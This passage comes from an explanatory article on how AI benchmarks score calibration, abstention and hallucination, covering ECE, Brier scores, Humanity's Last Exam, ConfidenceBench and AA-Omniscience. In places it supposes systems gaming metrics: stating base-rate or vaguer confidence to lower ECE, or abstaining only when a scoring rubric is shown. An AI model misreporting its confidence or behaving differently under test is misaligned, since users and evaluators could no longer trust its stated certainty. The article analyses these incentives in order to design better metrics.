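The colleague's fault is also easier to fix than that of a constant 50% forecast, which no relabelling can make useful. Anyone who keeps a record will notice that the colleague's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time and can correct for it, which would lower the Brier score to 0.16.

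A developer could exploit this on a public leaderboard. If it knows that its system answers 46% of a test correctly, it could have the system state 46% confidence on every question. The ECE would be close to zero, but the confidence figures would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

### When a dishonest forecast lowers the error

ECE isn't a proper score. With unlimited data, honest forecasts reach the best possible ECE of zero, but so does forecasting the base rate every time. With limited data, honest forecasts may not even have the lowest ECE on average.

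Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on ten days, and it rained on six of them. The forecaster now believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%. If each stated probability has its own bin, reporting 90% leaves the gap in the 70% bin unchanged and opens a new bin, for an expected ECE of 0.107. Falsely reporting 70% lowers the expected ECE to 0.073, because rain is likely and would bring the observed frequency in that bin closer to 70%. Under the Brier score, the same false report would raise the expected loss for that day from 0.09 to 0.13.

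A language model taking a test usually gets no feedback between questions, so it can't repair its record in this way. It can still lower its expected ECE by reporting vaguer probabilities. If it is 80% sure of one answer and 20% sure of another, its expected ECE on the pair is 0.32 when it reports those beliefs and 0.16 when it reports 50% for both. This advantage shrinks as the number of questions in each bin grows.

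Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began the systematic study of this problem for forecasters who see each outcome before making the next prediction. They call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty, at least approximately, by predicting the actual probability of the next outcome given the outcomes so far. They found that all existing measures are far from truthful. For some simple patterns of events, an honest forecaster's penalty grows as a power of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's penalty grows only roughly as a power of the logarithm of that number, or stays at zero.

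The subsampled smooth calibration error applies a smoothed calibration measure to random subsets of the forecasts. Honest forecasting receives an expected penalty at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

The later paper *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes the remaining incentive to lie more precisely. It distinguishes additive truthfulness, which limits how many points a strategic forecaster can gain over an honest one, from multiplicative truthfulness, which limits the ratio between their penalties. Either limit may hold only for independent events or for every possible pattern of events. A limit that holds for every pattern is a much stronger guarantee, since real events often depend on one another, as rainy days do.

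These measures would make a calibration column harder to game, but it would still be unsuitable as the headline metric, because even a truthful measure of calibration does not show how much a forecaster knows. For a test with a fixed set of questions, the Brier score already gives an exact incentive for honesty and also rewards knowledge, so there is little reason to rank forecasters by a more complicated measure that does neither completely.

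### The effect of accuracy

ECE also depends on how often a model is right, even if the way it states confidence stays the same. Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though neither adjusts its confidence to the question.

The less accurate model is worse calibrated in the sense that a user who believes its stated 90% confidence will be further from the truth. But the difference in ECE isn't evidence that the more accurate model assesses its own answers any better. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often treat it as evidence of this when they conclude that larger models, or models that reason before answering, assess their own limits better.

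They show that the effect doesn't require constant confidence. Suppose two overconfident models average 90% confidence on their right answers and 70% on their wrong ones, with the same spread around those averages. If one model's accuracy is 20 points higher, its ECE will be 0.16 lower. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. For the two models whose confidence is always 90%, it is 0.17 for the more accurate one and 0.33 for the other.

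To see how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open-weight model configurations on five sets of questions. Three pairs compared a small model with a larger one from the same family. The other five compared two reasoning settings of the same model, either on and off or high and low effort. The researchers measured confidence in three ways, using verbalized confidence, agreement among ten samples, and the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

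Across the 40 combinations of a pair and a question set, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. The more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE. That alone doesn't show that the advantage was an artefact, because better models might also be better at judging themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy, which together they call ACE:

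- **Matched outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which was typically 78% of them.
- **Reweighting.** They kept all the questions but gave extra weight to the stronger model's errors, until its weighted accuracy equalled the weaker model's.
- **Shared candidates.** They pooled the two models' answers and had both models rate every answer in the pool.

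In 265 of 720 comparisons, the model that looked better calibrated on the ordinary measure looked worse after the adjustment. The researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times to check how stable these reversals were, and 122 of them, about one in six of all 720 comparisons, held up in at least 95% of the resamples. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

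The adjustments can produce different rankings. For example, two versions of Qwen2.5 were tested on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 72% of the questions correctly and the 7-billion-parameter model 41%. Based on verbalized confidence, their ECEs were 0.21 and 0.33. Reweighting raised the larger model's ECE to 0.40, so the smaller model scored better. On questions with matched outcomes, their ECEs were almost equal. When both rated the same pool of answers, the larger model was clearly better again, at 0.19 against 0.28.

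Reweighting, which Yang and colleagues recommend as the default, also has a weakness. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.20, because its confidence is still 80%, so the weaker model would appear better calibrated. The method assumes that a model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, would stay the same if it were less accurate. That assumption fails for a model that appropriately lowers its confidence on harder questions. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the adjustment itself. The study still gives good reason to distrust small differences in ECE between models of very different accuracy, but it doesn't establish which of them is better calibrated.

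The influence of accuracy is a fault in a measure of calibration alone, because a system could rise in the calibration column just by answering more questions correctly. A measure of a system's overall value should reward accuracy, since users are better off with more right answers, and the Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.33 reflect that properly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The main example of a leaderboard that shows calibration error beside an accuracy ranking is the one for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, calls calibration error an important metric but ranks the systems by accuracy.

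Each system is prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then checks whether the answer matches the official one. Scale Labs uses the confidences and the results of these checks to compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This resembles ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more. For the ten answers in the table of bins above, the RMS error is 0.122, compared with an ECE of 0.12. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

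*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. The models usually claimed to be almost certain, even though their answers were almost always wrong. An article from Texas A&M (2026) gives early accuracies on the exam of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1.

The way the organizers chose the questions probably exaggerated this overconfidence. They tried each submitted question on several leading models and generally rejected it if a model answered correctly. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. If a perfectly calibrated model had been 80% sure of its answers to 1,000 submissions, it would have been right on 800, and the organizers would have thrown those out. On the remaining 200, its confidence would have been 80% and its accuracy zero. The filter affected the models used in it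 most and should matter less for later ones.

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, since a confident, correct answer is scored as confident and wrong. The organizers have corrected the test several times, most recently in a version released in September 2026. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate project to check and revise the questions, also reports calibration beside accuracy for eight models.

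By November 2026, the best accuracy on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 54.8%. The table below shows some of its 55 entries. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* names several of the systems and gives their results. The last column is the sum of the accuracy and the RMS error. This is the highest average confidence the system could have stated, because the RMS error is at least as large as the difference between a system's average confidence and its accuracy.

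| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| 6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| 10 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| 17 (Kimi K2.5) | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |

The systems in second and third place have nearly the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. A user who wants to know which answers to double-check has good reason to consider the second-placed system first, but couldn't tell this from the accuracy ranking. The system in twentieth place has the second-lowest calibration error in the table.

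From the bottom of the table to the top, calibration error falls 50 points, from 89% to 39%, while accuracy rises 52 points. The rise in accuracy could account for the fall in calibration error, since a system that always claimed about 92% confidence would produce the bottom row, and one that always claimed about 94% would produce the top row. The top system may be doing something more sophisticated, but its accuracy and calibration error are no evidence of it. The second-placed system's average confidence, however, can't have been above 67%, so it must have expressed much less confidence than the early models did.

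This effect will grow as accuracy rises. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions, the leading systems now answer more than 70% correctly. A system that is right 80% of the time can't have average overconfidence above 20 percentage points, even if it reports 100% confidence in every answer.

A system can rank high on the Scale Labs leaderboard without a calibration figure. Two of the top 13 entries have none, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fourth place.

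Scale Labs describes the high early errors, together with the low accuracy, as strong evidence of hallucination, meaning confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples to using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that always answers incorrectly and states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, yet its calibration error is zero. If it instead always answered correctly, still stating 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but its calibration error would be 100%.

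Both models are extreme and unlike any on the leaderboard. The early models got nearly every answer wrong, so a large calibration error could only mean overconfidence, and Scale Labs' interpretation was reasonable. That interpretation becomes less safe as accuracy approaches the middle of the range, where either overconfidence or underconfidence could produce the same error. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be better for a system to withhold a wrong answer than to give it with a correct label of 0% confidence.

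### ConfidenceBench

Unlike HLE, ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main measure. It also reports accuracy and ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each of the 15 models its 200 questions three times and averaged the results. Their baseline is 0.1875, the expected Brier score of a random guesser.

The table shows five of the models and the human volunteer. The fourth column is calculated from the accuracy and gives the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

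| System | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

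The two leading models reached almost the same Brier score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, and its stated confidence improved its score by 0.04 compared with giving every answer the same confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors but was better at signalling which answers were doubtful, which improved its score by 0.08. The volunteer's improvement was 0.10. The Brier score alone doesn't show this difference between the models, which matters to a user who can check the doubtful answers.

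Sorting by ECE would have produced a ranking that probably no buyer would prefer. It would have moved Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from a near tie for first place to sixth among the models, behind GPT-5 Nano, which answered 12 percentage points fewer questions correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked last and would have scored much better by stating 55% confidence every time. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was often wrong when its confidence was high. It also scored worse than both of Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

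ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Unlike ECE or the RMS error on HLE, it distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. A signed gap can hide errors that cancel, so it works best as a supplement.

How refusals were scored could affect the order in the middle of the table. When a model didn't give a usable answer, the researchers picked an option at random and recorded a confidence of 25%. This happened in 18.7% of GPT-5 Nano's responses. Most refusals across the benchmark were on questions about particular words in well-known books, and most of those occurred because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. A refusal on copyright grounds was therefore scored the same way as a response saying the model didn't know the answer.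 If the researchers had left refusals out, a model could have improved its score by refusing the hard questions.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study because it rests on one volunteer, who answered all the questions in a single session. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that person's accuracy is about 6 percentage points, and another person might have been far more or less confident. The volunteer's Brier score is also too close to the two leading models' scores to rank the three, since the models' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. The result shows that one person could match the best models on this test, but not how well calibrated people are in general.

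The differences in ECE are also small for a test of this size. A perfectly calibrated system that spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Systems that concentrate their answers in a few bins would have a lower chance ECE, but most of the ECEs between 0.05 and 0.09 are too close to rank. The questions are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan to turn the benchmark into a public leaderboard, which would need more questions to separate the leading systems.

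## Abstention and penalties for wrong answers

A system can also express doubt by declining to answer. An abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, so rewarding sensible abstention requires a different score. The usual one gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

### When answering pays

If a system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, and declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

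p > L/(1 + L).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The table gives the average points for answering at four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the case L = 0, where the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right should still guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining.

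Exams for people have long used small penalties for wrong answers. The SAT, an American college-entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This set the threshold for answering at a 20% chance of being right, so a blind guess earned nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option did better on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

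In a 1957 paper on character recognition, C. K. Chow studied the option of rejecting a doubtful character, then published the general rule in 1970. In the usual version of Chow's rule, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and γ for a rejection, where γ is between 0 and 1. The system should answer when its chance of being wrong is no more than γ. This is the rule above with γ = 1/(1 + L). A penalty of L = 3 corresponds to γ = 0.25, so it suits a user for whom one wrong answer is as bad as four unanswered questions.

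If a system states its confidence and the examiner applies the threshold, this kind of score is proper, meaning the system can't gain by misreporting. But it isn't strictly proper, because every report on the same side of the threshold gets the same score. At a penalty of 3, a system that is 80% sure gets the same score if it reports 99%. The score tests only whether a system's confidence is above or below the threshold, just as accuracy on yes-or-no forecasts tests only whether it is above or below 50%.

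### Two models on SimpleQA

Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can reverse an accuracy ranking. Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, so it almost never declined. The table gives their scores, in points per 100 questions, at several penalties.

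| Error penalty | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A system that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | −17.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

o4-mini leads on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.08. Anyone who thinks that a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5-mini. o4-mini attempted 60.6 more questions in every 100, which brought it 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Roughly speaking, its extra attempts succeeded one time in 13.

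OpenAI had published a similar comparison in September 2025, in *Why language models hallucinate*. There, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. These figures differ by a few points from those in *Nature* but show the same pattern.

At a penalty of 1, a system that never answers scores higher than both models. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, and at that penalty answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A system that estimated the reliability of its answers accurately and applied the correct threshold would never have a negative expected score, because it could always decline to answer. A negative score therefore means that the system misjudged its answers or used a different threshold. The text of a SimpleQA question doesn't mention a penalty, so it doesn't give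 a model the information needed to choose the threshold.

A public ranking topped by a system that declines every question would attract ridicule, and developers could climb it by making their systems answer fewer questions. One remedy is to list the system that always declines as a baseline, as ConfidenceBench does with its random guesser, so that readers can see which systems are worth consulting at the chosen penalty. Another is to publish the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, so that readers can calculate scores at a different penalty.

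### Telling the system the penalty

An open rubric is a test question that states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Without one, a penalty partly tests whether the system has guessed the examiner's preferences. If two systems have identical knowledge, but one answers whenever it is more than 50% sure and the other only when it is more than 90% sure, the first will score higher at a penalty of 1 and the second at a penalty of 9. If the question states the penalty, both can use the right threshold, and one system can be the best at every penalty.

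Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on four frontier models, using the whole SimpleQA test. The experiment's code notebook, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, runs each model on the questions under different instructions about abstaining, grades the replies with SimpleQA's own grading prompt, and resamples the results to estimate how likely the differences are to be due to chance. Because the questions and grading stay the same, the experiment can separate the effect of the instructions from differences in what the models know.

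Open rubrics also let an examiner check whether a system adjusts its threshold to the penalty. Suppose a system takes a 1,000-question test twice. At a penalty of 3 it answers 400 questions and gets 300 right, and at a penalty of 9 it answers 250 of the same questions and gets 240 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 75% in the first run and 96% in the second, which looks acceptable for thresholds of 75% and 90%. But of the 150 answers it gave only in the first run, just 60 were right, or 40%. Those answers lowered its score by 210 points, and it should have declined nearly all of them. A system that followed the rule would have gotten 75% to 90% of them right.

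Stating a rubric doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often abstained even when their stated confidence was well above the threshold. Larger models may be more consistent, but a model can score low under an open rubric because it applies the rule poorly as well as because it misjudges its answers.

A more basic objection is that real users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot when Santa Anna was vice president doesn't add that a right date earns one point and a wrong one loses three. A developer could train a system to abstain sensibly when the prompt includes a rubric and guess freely when it doesn't. The system would do well on an open-rubric leaderboard, but its ordinary users would get as many false answers as before.

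This objection is right about default behaviour. To measure what a system does for ordinary users, a leaderboard needs some questions that don't state how answers will be scored. The organizers would have to choose the penalty for wrong answers on those questions, and they could publish it so that developers know the target. Any choice is somewhat arbitrary, but so is scoring by accuracy, which sets the penalty at zero.

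The objection is weaker for systems that a company builds into a product. The company usually writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and it can state the penalty there. A pharmacy might set the penalty at 9, while a quiz game company might set it at 0. An open-rubric test is useful to these buyers because it measures whether the same model can adjust its caution to the stated penalty.

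*Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few new tests that reward caution would not be enough, because hundreds of established tests would still reward guessing. OpenAI wants the established tests to be scored differently. This can sometimes be done with existing questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has taken the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and added an option to decline.

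### Scores that cover every threshold

If users' penalties for wrong answers differ and examiners don't know them, examiners can evaluate a system at many confidence thresholds. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, usually lowers risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage across thresholds.

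The ten answers used earlier to illustrate expected calibration error give the following curve.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0% |
| 85% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 60% | 17% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 45% | 90% | 33% |
| 35% | 100% | 30% |

A user's average loss at any point on the curve is risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage). For a user with a penalty of 3, the loss from declining an answer is γ = 0.25. This user accepts the four answers with confidence above 75%, one of which is wrong, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25. The user would have done equally well by accepting no answers, because only half of the answers the system gave with 85% confidence were right.

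Researchers commonly summarize the curve by the area under it. They accept the answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, and average the risks measured after each step. A smaller area is better, and both higher accuracy and better discrimination reduce it. The examiner doesn't have to choose a particular penalty to use this measure.

The area depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, though, not on the confidence levels. If the system halved every confidence level, the area would stay the same, but a user who required 75% would no longer accept any answers. The area also averages over levels of coverage that a user might never choose. Two systems can have equal areas even if one is safer when answering only a fifth of the questions and the other is safer when answering nearly all of them.

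Ties are also a problem for systems that state confidence in round numbers. Two of the ten answers above have 85% confidence, one right and one wrong, and the same is true at 60%. The area is 0.16 if the right answer comes first in each pair and 0.21 if the wrong one does.

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement that treats the stated confidence levels as accurate. ECUAS stands for the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, which are systems that give an answer with a measure of doubt. The metric averages the costs of users with every possible rejection cost γ, assuming that each user accepts an answer when its stated chance of error is at most γ. Each rejection cost is weighted in proportion to γ to the power n − 1, so the parameter n determines which users count most.

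For an open question with n = 1, all rejection costs γ between 0 and 1 have equal weight. When a system states confidence q, users with γ below 1 − q reject the answer and incur a cost of γ, which contributes (1 − q)²/2 to the average. The others accept it and incur a cost of 0 if it is right or 1 if it is wrong. Doubling the average, to match the scaling that Estienne and colleagues use, gives a cost of (1 − q)² for a right answer and 1 + q² for a wrong one.

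That is the Brier score plus 1 for each wrong answer, so its average on open questions is the error rate plus the Brier score. It also equals 1 minus the reward that Damani and colleagues used to stop models from giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. They started from training a model, while Estienne and colleagues started from a user deciding whether to accept an answer. Because both approaches led to the same measure, the case for accuracy minus the Brier score as a headline metric on open questions is stronger.

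Setting n = 0 gives the most weight to users with low rejection costs, who need to be nearly certain before accepting an answer. The loss is then 1 − q for a right answer and 1 − q − ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table compares the two versions.

| Answer and stated confidence | Cost with n = 0 | Cost with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Right, 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong, 60% | 1.32 | 1.36 |
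| Wrong, 99% | 4.62 | 1.98 |

The version with n = 0 resembles the log score but avoids its loophole. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence receives a penalty of 1, and an honest system's expected penalty falls steadily from there as its answer becomes more likely to be right. Like the log score, this version would need a cap on stated confidence. As n becomes very large, ECUAS approaches the ordinary error rate and almost stops depending on confidence.

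Estienne and colleagues compared these measures on several classifiers. One was VGG19, an image classifier tested on pictures in 100 categories. Its original confidence levels were much too high. Recalibrating them cut the expected calibration error from 0.20 to 0.04 and improved ECUAS with n = 0 from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means no better than always reporting how common each category is. The area under the risk-coverage curve got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092. Before recalibration, someone who relied on the classifier's stated confidence would have gained almost nothing from it, but the area under the curve did not reflect this.

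The choice of n can also change a ranking. On a simpler set of pictures in ten categories, VGG19's error rate was 6.8% of the naive system's, compared with 8.2% for the much smaller ResNet20, but VGG19 was more overconfident. VGG19 ranked above ResNet20 with n = 1 and below it with n = 0.

Estienne and colleagues tested language models on 455 questions from TriviaQA. They judged every answer by hand because they had found that automatic grading was often wrong and its mistakes greatly affected the rankings. They measured each model's confidence in several ways, including stated confidence and token probability. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the areas under the risk-coverage curves were almost the same, at 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.025 for token probability. With n = 0, stated confidence did far worse, at 0.46 against 0.27. With n = 1, the two were again close, at 0.188 and 0.182.

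With stated confidence, the reported area for Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, was 0.673, which is puzzlingly high. Only 23% of its answers were wrong, so even ranking every wrong answer above every right one would give an area of only about 0.57. The most likely explanation is how the calculation handles ties. ECUAS avoids this problem because it scores each answer separately and adds up the results.

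ECUAS assumes that users act on the stated confidence. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong measure for someone who sets the confidence threshold by trial. A company that tests a system on 1,000 of its own past cases can find the threshold that works best, and then only the ranking of answers by confidence matters. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this, so a general leaderboard should reward confidence levels that people can use without adjustment.

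### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard that uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to software libraries. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The models answer from memory, without web search, and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

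Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers earn 0, so a model that can reliably give only the rough figure loses no points by giving it.

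The instruction tells the model that this rubric scores errors worse than abstentions, but not by how much. A model that responded by answering only when its confidence was at least 90% would score lower than one that used a 50% threshold, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.4 points on average. Developers can read the formula and train for the 50% threshold, but the instruction alone does not specify it.

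In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, announced in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The table shows four of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The third column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, except for the published net score of 4.8.

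| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. A ranking by accuracy would not have shown this difference. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

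The low scores partly reflect how the benchmark was built. The firm tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure that the set was hard enough. Like accuracy, the net score depends on the difficulty of the questions. A score of zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones on these questions, not that it is as likely to be wrong as right in ordinary use.

A penalty of 1 is also low enough that a system can rank first while guessing often, if its accuracy is high. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch, with a net score of 13. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53%, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. It seldom declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. At a penalty of 3 it would have scored about −67, far below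 the 0 that a system would get by never answering.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark by removing questions that had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so results from the two aren't comparable.

The leading models now score far above zero. In the table on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which predates the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

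Gemini 4 Carbon gives nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also 17 fewer wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore better for users whose penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5. A penalty that low might suit someone who checks every answer anyway. Above that threshold, Gemini 4 Carbon is better, and its lead grows with the penalty.

The gap between second and third place is too small to matter. Jackson and colleagues found that scores barely changed when they repeated the original test ten times with some of the models, but repeating the test doesn't remove the luck in which questions it contains. With 3,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

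Training on published questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private questions when it launched the new version. Net scores differed by 0.2 points on average, and the models ranked in nearly the same order.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The leaderboard's second measure, the hallucination rate, leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. Most people would instead take it to be the share of answers that are false, or perhaps the share of questions that lead to a false answer. An example with two hypothetical systems, each given 100 questions, shows how much the difference matters.

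| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Declined | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong, share of answers given | 25% | 60% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 50% | 37.5% |
| Net score | 40 | −10 |

System A is wrong less often than System B by either of the ordinary definitions, and it gives three times as many right answers. Yet its hallucination rate is higher, because the rate is calculated only over the questions a system did not answer correctly. System A gave wrong answers to 20 of its 40 such questions (50%), and System B to 30 of its 80 (37.5%).

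Learning new facts can make the rate worse. If system A learned the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. It would make no more errors than before, but its rate would rise from 50% to 67%.

The hallucination rate can conflict with the net score reported beside it. If a perfectly calibrated system is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, it should answer them all. It would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of about 20, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. Declining every question would reduce the hallucination rate to 0% and the net score to 0.

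A model can therefore do well on hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. In an earlier snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, based on the old question set, MiniCPM5-1B ranked first, with a rate of 1%. Judging by its name, the model has about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It probably knew few of the answers and got its low rate by declining almost every question.

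The rate measures how often a model answers when it would have done better to decline, so "guessing rate" would be a better name. It is useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. For example, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy at launch, so the gap between their rates of 81% and 64% reflects a difference in how readily they guessed. As a headline metric, it would reward models for knowing little and declining to answer, though it is still a small part of the firm's composite index.

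In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark, so GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was at least the 68% of Claude Fable 5.1. It therefore got at most about 19% of these difficult questions wrong, and its net score was at least about 49. A hallucination rate of 59% thus doesn't mean that more than half of what a model states is false. But Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 5% of the same questions wrong, so GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses too freely for a user who can't check its answers.

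## Why accuracy and task success dominate the headline figures

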